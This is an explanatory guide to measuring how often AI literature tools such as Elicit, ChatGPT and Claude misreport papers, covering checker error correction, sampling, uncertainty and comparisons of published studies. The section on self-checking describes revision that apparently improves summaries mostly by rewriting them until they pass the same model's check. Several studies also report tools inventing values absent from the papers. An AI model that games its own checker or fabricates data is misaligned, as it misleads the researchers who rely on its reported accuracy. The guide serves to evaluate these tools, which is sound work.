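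*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both for five checkers on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact. The table uses the definitions above. The paper treats "supported" as the positive result, so its "specificity" appears in the table as sensitivity.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 54% | 90% |
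| The checker built into OpenScholar | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% |
| RAGAS, a widely used scoring program | 96% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model that tests whether one text implies another | 97% | 25% |

The researchers then ran all five on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The most lenient checker marked about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked up to about 18%. They also compared three of the checkers on 300 cited sentences. The three mostly passed the same citations, but when one checker flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. Error rates from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same checker in the same way.

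A more expensive model doesn't remove the problem. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a web page, many of them with deliberate errors. When the models judged whether the page supported the claim, their agreement with the human-reviewed labels ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. The differences in F1 were too small to separate the models statistically, although the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about 50 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Models with similar F1 scores differed in whether they mostly missed errors or mostly raised false alarms, and anyone correcting an error rate needs to know which their checker does.

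### Correcting the reported rate

A checker's sensitivity and specificity can be estimated from a sample of claims that people have labelled:

1. Draw a random sample of claims from the tool's own answers.
2. Have people who know the subject label each claim, without seeing the checker's verdicts.
3. Run the checker on the same claims, with the same source text and settings as in the full test.
4. Divide the unsupported claims it flagged by all the unsupported claims to get the sensitivity, and the supported claims it passed by all the supported claims to get the specificity.

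Here, "unsupported" covers both "contradicted" and "not stated". A single measure of agreement isn't enough. *Sci-Surf* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.45 between a model and people on 90 digests of papers, but readers can't tell from that number whether the model was too strict or too lenient.

The claims that a checker flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

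Solving this for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 90%, like AttrScore-3B in the table, flags 200 of a tool's 1,000 claims. The reported rate is 20%, and the correction gives:

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.54 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.44 = 0.23

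So about 227 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. The checker flagged 123 of them, missed 104, and wrongly flagged 77 supported claims. The reported 20% was close to the true rate of about 23% only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Correcting only for false alarms, as in Factored Verification, would have given 12%, about half the true rate.

The correction magnifies small errors in its inputs. If the specificity were 88% instead of 90%, the true rate would be 19%, and if it were 92%, the true rate would be 26%. The errors are magnified more as the sum of sensitivity and specificity gets closer to 100%. When the sum is exactly 100%, the checker flags good and bad claims equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

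The labellers can also get the same answer by labelling one random sample of the flagged claims and another of the passed claims. In this example, they would find that about 61% of the flags were right and about 13% of the passes were wrong. Applying these shares to the 200 flagged and 800 passed claims again gives about 227 errors. This method takes less work when errors are rare, because a simple random sample would contain few of them.

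#### Why the sample has to come from the tool

The sensitivity and specificity from a published test cannot replace the labelling, as the figures from Goo and colleagues show. With a specificity of 90%, AttrScore-3B should flag at least 10% of citations even if all of them are good, but it flagged only about 3% in the AI-written answers. The formula would then give a negative error rate. DeBERTa-NLI, with a specificity of 25%, should have flagged at least 75%, but it flagged no more than about 18%. Both checkers evidently passed citations in these answers much more often than supported claims in SciFact, perhaps because the AI-written sentences stayed closer to the wording of their sources.

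Sensitivity also depends on how hard the errors are to detect. Goo and colleagues designed a way to set a checker's threshold so that it catches a chosen share of errors. Their program takes claims that people have labelled unsupported and sorts them by the checker's score, from least to most supported. To catch 90% of errors with 100 labelled claims, it uses the 91st score as the threshold and flags every new claim at or below it. On average, this catches at least 90% of new errors if they resemble the labelled ones.

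The researchers set the threshold using easy errors, in which the passage came from the right paper but was unrelated to the claim. The checker caught 90% of these errors, but only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage was on the right topic. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the promised rate but leaves people more flags to review.

A checker calibrated on invented sleep results might miss a dropped "may" or a result for the wrong form of creatine. The labelled sample should be large enough to measure the checker's sensitivity to each kind of error that matters. If it contains few errors of one kind, people can plant some in correct claims, but they should report those results separately, because planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones.

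The checker's results also depend on the text it receives. Goo and colleagues found that cutting each passage off at a fixed length raised the apparent error rate severalfold, because the supporting sentence was often in the part that was cut.

### When the checker and the writer are the same model

A model that checks its own summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error. If it treats creatine ethyl ester as another name for creatine when writing the summary, it may do the same when comparing the summary with the abstract. The claim will then look supported, and asking again won't help. For substances, comparing their identifiers in a database avoids this risk.

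There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with summaries of papers. The best evidence is in the appendix to Factored Verification, where George and Stuhlmüller varied which model wrote the summary, which criticised it, and which counted the errors before and after revision. The counts are unadjusted.

| Writer | Critic | Judge | Errors before | Errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
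| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.51 | −67% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | −56% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −49% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | −32% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | −23% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.85 | −12% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | +10% |

Revision appeared to work best when the same model criticised and judged the summaries. Errors fell by a third when ChatGPT wrote, criticised and judged the summaries, but rose by a tenth when GPT-4 judged the same kind of revision. Part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from rewriting the summary until it passes one model's check. A company that revises its summaries with a model and reports an error rate from the same model will make its product look more accurate than it is.

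The same table shows no sign that the models judged their own writing more leniently. Before any revision, GPT-4 counted more errors in its own summaries than in ChatGPT's (1.55 versus 0.89), and ChatGPT also counted slightly more in its own (0.97 versus 0.84). But these counts include only the errors that the judges flagged, not those they missed. Both models came from OpenAI and are now three years old.

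Using a second model from another company is a sensible precaution, but its usefulness depends on which claims that model checks. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 labels the claims in AI-written papers, and a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-examines those that GPT-5.4 marked as contradictory. This removes false alarms but can't catch errors in the claims that GPT-5.4 passed. To test for shared blind spots, the second model must also check some of those claims.

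Disagreement within a panel of models can also show where a person is most needed. For their reference answers, Leung and colleagues had six models from three companies make 1,248 judgements. The models were unanimous on 870, and a human reviewer confirmed these. Where the models disagreed about factual support, no single model matched the reviewer more than 67% of the time. The reviewer could see the models' verdicts, which may have made the unanimous ones harder to question. Goo and colleagues say a majority vote isn't a substitute for human labels, because it has no independent standard of what counts as supported.

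The second model should receive only the claim and the source, not the tool's explanation of why the claim is right. Li, Lin and colleagues warn that a model may echo the framing of the sentence it is checking. People should likewise label the claim before reading the second model's critique, and change the label only if they can find the reason for the critique in the paper.

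## Turning the checks into an error rate and comparing tools

An error rate means little until you know what it is a share of. The creatine answer has three different error rates, all correct. Counted by claim, the rate is 60%, because three of its five claims are unsupported. Counted by answer, it is 100%, because the only answer contains an error. Counted by quotation, it is 0%, because the one quotation matches the abstract word for word.

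### What the rate is a share of

Gawelczyk, Chycki and colleagues (2026) used Elicit to draft 325 fields of data for their review, *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*. Two people then checked the fields against the papers and found three errors. Elicit had given the size of one group as the size of a whole study, the lower end of a confidence interval as the result, and a measurement from before the diet as the one from after it.

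Three errors in 325 fields is 0.9%, but the errors were in three of the review's 15 study entries, which is 20.0%. Gawelczyk and colleagues call the 0.9% more informative, and I agree when the question is how carefully to read each field. The 20% matters more to someone about to pool the 15 entries into one result, because a single wrong number can spoil an entry. Both rates may be too low, since the two people started from Elicit's drafts and could have overlooked a plausible error.

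The error rate also depends on whether you pool all the items or average the rates for each article. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a test in health economics, calculates accuracy separately for each article. Suppose a tool gets two of five items wrong in one article and two of 50 in another. Pooling the items gives an error rate of 7%, but averaging the two articles' rates gives 22%.

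An error rate per claim also doesn't count what the tool left out, so a tool that writes very little can look accurate. In a table of extracted data, the checker can count an empty cell as an error if the paper reports the missing data. To find omissions in prose, the checker needs to list each paper's main results before reading the tool's answer.

The share of unsupported claims is the best main figure for most purposes. It helps to also report the share of answers with at least one serious error, and to keep the rates for altered quotations and for quotations that don't support the claim separate from both figures.

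### Drawing the sample

For a fair sample, every tool should get the same questions in the same week, and the questions should be ones that people really ask. The checker then draws claims at random from the answers, because picking claims that look suspicious is a good way to find errors but exaggerates how common they are.

Errors often concentrate in one kind of claim. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items from clinical trials wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned numbers of participants. A random sample of 100 items would contain about five errors, roughly four of them about participants, and would reveal almost nothing about other kinds of error. Drawing a separate sample for each kind of claim, such as substances, numbers and directions of effect, is better. Each sample's error rate can then be weighted by how common that kind of claim is in the answers.

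The mix of questions can affect the error rate more than the choice of tool does. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI and human extraction agreed on 82.5% of 120 items. Agreement was 100% on study design and 60% on what the studies had examined, so asking more questions about study design would raise the overall figure.

One mistake can also cause several others. If a model picks the wrong main outcome from a trial, the size and timing of that outcome will be wrong as well. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials, counts only the original mistake. Of the 70 items the model will extract from each trial, 26 depend on another item. The creatine table uses the same rule, so the wrong name counts only once.

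### Serious and trivial errors

The plan for the Claude test also sorts errors by severity. An inconsequential error most likely doesn't affect interpretation of the data. A minor error, such as a small rounding error, may affect it. A major error, such as a fabricated value or a completely wrong calculation, would lead to inaccurate conclusions if uncorrected.

Combining these grades into a single score requires weights, and the choice of weights can decide which tool ranks higher. Suppose that in 100 claims, tool A makes two major and three minor errors, while tool B makes only ten minor errors. A has half as many errors as B, but if a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, A scores 13 and B scores 10, so B is better. The ranking flips at a weight of 3.5, and no experiment can determine whether a reversed finding is 3.5 times as bad as a rounding error. Publishing the count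 for each grade lets readers apply their own weights.

### How certain the rate is

Finding no errors doesn't prove that there are none to find. When Codex altered none of its 100 quotations about the Spanish plume, its true rate could still have been near 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no altered quotation in 100 is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This leads to a handy rule for samples without a single error:

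highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked

NotebookLM altered seven of 101 quotations, or 6.9%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, is roughly 3% to 14%. If the two tools were equally prone to altering quotations, a split as uneven as seven to none would occur in only about 1.4% of such tests. The difference is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

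These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in the same answer tend to cluster. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by

1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation

where the correlation measures how strongly errors in the same answer go together. To measure an error rate of 20% to within five points either way, a checker needs about 250 independent claims. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 540 claims from 108 answers. At seven minutes per claim, that is 63 hours of work, which helps explain why so many published tests are small. If an automated checker assigned the labels, the interval also has to include the uncertainty in its sensitivity and specificity.

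### Elicit on seven reviews

*Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews* (Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed independent test of a literature-summary tool. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, and data extraction means copying details such as the species or the dose from each study into a table. The team compared Elicit's extractions with their own from seven systematic reviews they had already published, on subjects including pesticides and zebrafish, eyespots that deter predators, and low-carbon buildings. Elicit gave them free access but had no part in designing the study.

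The researchers took eight papers from each review for writing the prompts and another eight for the test. A variable, or one question asked of every paper, passed if Elicit got at least seven of the eight papers right, and the researchers allowed themselves up to five attempts at each prompt. Of 90 variables, 70 passed, but only 30 did so at the first attempt. The prompts that people had used for the original reviews were often too vague. For example, Elicit got only four of eight papers right with the prompt "How the evidence was combined". After four rounds, the prompt was a long paragraph of definitions and Elicit got all eight right.

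On the new papers, that prompt got six out of eight. Of the 70 variables, 48 passed again, and Elicit's accuracy was 86.6% on the 67 variables that the researchers used throughout. Most of the drop from 70 to 48 comes from testing on so few papers. If every prompt were right 86.6% of the time, only about 71% of them would get seven or more of eight papers right, close to the observed 69% (48 of 70). For the same reason, a prompt that is right 80% of the time has an even chance of passing on one set of eight papers. Anyone who tunes a prompt therefore needs to test it on new papers to find out how good it is.

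The 86.6% also leaves out the 20 variables that never passed. Someone who types a question into Elicit without tuning it should expect a lower figure.

Two people had independently extracted the answers for 26 of the variables, which were mostly about whether a paper contained things like a conflict-of-interest statement. They disagreed on 4 of 208 values (1.9%), while Elicit disagreed with the reference answers on 22 (10.6%). These rates aren't quite comparable, because two people who make the same mistake don't disagree, but the gap is much too large to be chance. Elicit did as well as the people on half of these variables. On the others, it mistook ethics approval for a registered study protocol, missed most funding statements, and sometimes reported conflict-of-interest statements in papers that had none.

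When Lagisz and colleagues checked the mismatches, they also found eight mistakes in the human data, less than 1% of the values, and corrected them before scoring. This method slightly favours the tool. The researchers reopened a paper only when Elicit disagreed with the human data, so a mistake that both had made would still count as a correct answer.

The test's main gap is that it left out the numbers used to calculate effect sizes, because these are often in tables and figures that the cheaper version of Elicit couldn't read. It therefore provides little evidence of how often Elicit reverses or exaggerates a finding.

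#### The same paper, a different quotation

The researchers repeated the extraction from a second user account, with the same prompts and papers. They did it once more in June 2025, after Elicit had switched all its users to a "high accuracy" mode. The table compares each repeat with the original run, as shares of 536 values.

| | Second account | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted value matched | 89% | 77% |
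| Quotation matched | 37% | 10% |
| Quotation differed | 46% | 77% |
| Quotation missing in at least one run | 16% | 14% |
| Explanation matched | 29% | 0% |
| Accuracy (86.6% in the original run) | 85.6% | 82.1% |

The study's abstract seems to have swapped the quotations that matched between accounts with those that differed. It reports that 46% matched, but according to the counts in the results section, 46% differed (248 of 536) and only 200 matched.

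A changed quotation may still be correct. A paper may describe its participants as "60 adults" in the abstract and "sixty volunteers" in the methods section, and either passage supports the number 60. The researchers tested whether the wording matched, not whether the quotation supported the value. Values changed far less often than quotations, which suggests that many of the new quotations were just as good. Some of the changed values were also harmless, since 15 of about 50 mismatches between the accounts differed only in wording or format.

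A check applies to only one run. If a colleague opens the same paper in another account and sees a different quotation, somebody has to check again. Saving the output with the date avoids this.

The upgrade doesn't seem to have made Elicit more accurate. The researchers found the drop from 86.6% to 82.1% just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), but they used a test meant for runs on different papers, and both runs covered the same ones. Comparing the runs value by value is more sensitive. By the researchers' count, 60 values went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, which would be very unlikely if the upgrade had made no difference (p < 0.001). That p-value is only approximate, because these counts imply a slightly bigger drop than the published accuracies do and values from the same paper aren't independent. The researchers had also tuned their prompts on the old version,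 so new prompts might have recovered some of the loss.

Reports from deep-research systems vary much more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's April 2026 deep-research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of links that appeared in both by the total number of different links in the two. The median was just over 0.01, or about two shared links between reports that typically had 79 each. The same calculation for the names of organisations, products and other things the reports mentioned gave a median of 0.12.

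This was one open-ended question, and different web pages can support the same claim. A question about a fixed set of papers would leave much less room for variation. But someone who checks only one report learns little about the product as a whole, so a fair test needs many questions or several runs of each.

### Three more tests of data extraction

*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with summaries of 20 randomised trials on a German-language platform for nurses. One person had written each summary and another had checked it. The researchers judged seven variables per trial. They found that Elicit gave more correct information than the summary in 29.3% of comparisons, equal information in 20.7%, partial information with important data missing in 45.7%, and different or wrong information in 4.3%.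 They added the "more" label during peer review. Elicit gave more detail than the summary about study design in every trial, but left out important data about treatment effects in 19 of the 20.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Elicit and ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on 30 papers from three reviews. Each tool had to extract the population, the study design and one result specific to the review from each paper, for 90 extractions per tool. Elicit got 80 completely right and missed a single data point in each of three more. The researchers counted those three as correct too, which raised its score from 89% to 92%. ChatGPT's score rose from 84% to 89% in the same way. On the review-specific result, Elicit scored 77%. Four of its extractions contained incorrect data, including values that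 appeared nowhere in the paper.

Elicit alone was wrong in six extractions and ChatGPT alone in ten, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). The two tools made the same mistake only once, so comparing their outputs would have exposed nearly all the errors. Every paper contained the requested information, so the test couldn't show whether the tools report when a detail is missing.

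By far the largest study is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items from six reviews that were under way. In one arm, versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024 extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the other, people did all the work. Judges who didn't know which arm the data came from compared the results. The AI-assisted arm was right on 91.0% of items and made major errors on 2.5%, compared with 89.0% and 2.7% for the human arm. Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found time hard to track consistently.

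| | What the study tested | Reference answers | Main result | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagisz and colleagues | Elicit with tuned prompts | Data from the team's own reviews | 86.6% of values matched | Not reported |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Elicit, mostly with its standard prompts | Summaries for nurses | 4.3% different or wrong, 45.7% incomplete | Not reported |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | Elicit and ChatGPT with tuned prompts | Data extracted by two people | 92% and 89% correct, allowing one missing data point | Not reported |
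| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude followed by a human check | A more thorough human extraction | 91.0% correct, compared with 89.0% for people alone | Median of 41 minutes per study |

### Why these percentages can't be ranked

Elicit scored slightly higher than ChatGPT in the only study that tested both on the same papers. The table's scores of 89% for ChatGPT and 86.6% for Elicit come from different studies, so they don't show that ChatGPT is better.

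The score depends most on how incomplete answers are counted. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, Elicit scores about 96% if they count as correct and 50% if they count as wrong. Counting them as wrong gives 89% in the study by Helms Andersen and colleagues, where the reference answers were short and the prompts named the details wanted. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, a person had corrected Claude's errors before the figure was calculated, so it isn't a score for Claude.

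People judging the same output also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that two reviewers gave the same verdict on only 75.8% to 87.2% of extracted outcome data, depending on the model. With that much disagreement, a gap of two or three points between studies isn't meaningful.

Narrow confidence intervals can make such gaps look more certain than they are. Gartlehner and colleagues give a 95% interval of 90.4% to 91.6%, which is what the formula gives for 9,341 independent items. But the items came from only 63 studies, about 148 from each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same study would widen the interval from ±0.6 percentage points to about ±1.7.

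The human baseline varies just as much. Two people disagreed on 1.9% of values in one study, people working without AI were wrong on 11.0% in another, and Helms Andersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single human extractor's error rate was above 15%. A vendor can make almost any tool look "as good as a human" by choosing the right baseline. Researchers also present tools as comparable to people. *Digital Health Interventions to Prevent Posttraumatic Arthritis After Traumatic Knee Injury* justifies its use of Elicit by citing "similar accuracy" of 81.4% for Elicit and 86.7% for people, but Elicit's error rate was 40% higher (18.6% compared with 13.3%).

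Time savings need the same care, because checking takes most of the time that remains. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people took an average of 36 minutes per paper. The chatbot took 27 seconds, and a person then took 13 minutes to review its work. The saving was therefore about 63%, though it would be 99% if the review were left out. A pilot study in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* found a smaller saving. Two researchers who could see a model's answers took 83 seconds per task instead of 114, and their accuracy was 85% instead of 80%.

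To compare two tools, a checker has to run them on the same papers with the same questions, and use the same labels and the same rule for splitting their reports into claims. Onweller and colleagues paired each sentence with its citations using ordinary code rather than a language model, so that every system's report was split the same way. The checker can then set aside the claims that both tools got right or both got wrong, and count how often each was right when the other was wrong.

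### Vendors' figures and the products of 2026

Elicit publishes more about its accuracy than most of its competitors. These are its own figures, or figures it chose to publish:

- Elicit puts the accuracy of its data extraction at 94%, according to its own automated evaluation.
- Elicit also reports 99.4% from a client, the German consulting firm VDI/VDE, which compared 1,502 correct extractions with 9 incorrect ones.
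- The 96.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the previous section is also the company's own figure.

The client's figure of 99.4% may be accurate for its own review, which was about education, but a company has little reason to publish checks that went badly. The figure is close to the 99.1% of fields that Elicit got right in the review by Gawelczyk and colleagues, but well above the 82% to 92% it scored in the tests by Lagisz and colleagues and by Helms Andersen and colleagues. In July and August 2026, Elicit announced good results on BioASQ, a test of finding biomedical papers, and on its own new benchmark for decisions in the life sciences. Neither announcement gives a rate for misreported papers.

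Independent tests lag behind the products. The three studies of Elicit used versions from 2024 and 2025. Gawelczyk and colleagues used it in September and October 2025, when it ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, and they couldn't find out which model handled each paper. The low error rate they found is encouraging, but it comes from one small review. The closest thing to an independent test of Consensus is still the one from McGill University, which didn't produce an error rate. There seems to be no independent error rate for SciSpace on a model released in 2026.

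Deep-research systems have been studied more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks with 100 tasks each. In the older one, from 2025, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the newer one, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. DRACO uses different tasks and scoring rules, so the lower scores don't mean that the systems got worse.

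The planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, should give better evidence on a recent model. The test will also repeat the extraction after a week and after a month to check whether the answers change. It shares a weakness with the Elicit study, because nobody will check the items on which the two methods agree.

### How much to check by hand

Sampling can show how good a tool is, but it doesn't make a particular answer safe to use. In *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes*, a reviewer inspects 20% of the AI's output, which is reasonable for estimating accuracy. But if three of a summary's 50 claims are seriously wrong, a random check of ten claims would miss all three about half the time.

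How much to check should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) proposes three levels of automation for different kinds of data, based on the complexity of the task and the harm an error could do. In the models tested, what they extracted was usually right, but they often left out key information, so checking only what the tool wrote isn't enough for important work. The levels below apply the same idea to summaries. They are a judgement based on the error rates above and have not been tested experimentally.

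| Use | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Getting to know a subject | Open the papers behind any claim that surprises you or that you plan to repeat |
| Notes or a report for colleagues | Check every number, chemical name and causal claim against the source, and a random sample of the rest |
| A thesis or published paper | Check every claim you use against the full text |
| Data for a systematic review | Check every value, and look for results the tool left out |
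| A decision about treatment, dose or chemical safety | Have two qualified people check the full papers independently, and treat the summary only as a way to find them |

Researchers disagree about whether a person or the AI tool should extract data first for a systematic review. Lagisz and colleagues and Helms Andersen and colleagues want a person to extract the data without seeing the tool's answers, then another person to settle any differences. Gartlehner and colleagues had a model extract the data and a person verify it, which saved time and did no worse than people working without the model. Their verifiers were experienced reviewers who knew they were looking for mistakes. Extracting the value before looking at the tool's answer is safer for less practised reviewers, and for any result that would change the review's conclusion.

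A tool that was accurate enough to check lightly can suddenly need closer checking after an update, as the upgrade to Elicit showed. Rerunning a saved set of about 50 claims with known labels after each update takes little time and will reveal a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of a few percentage points.
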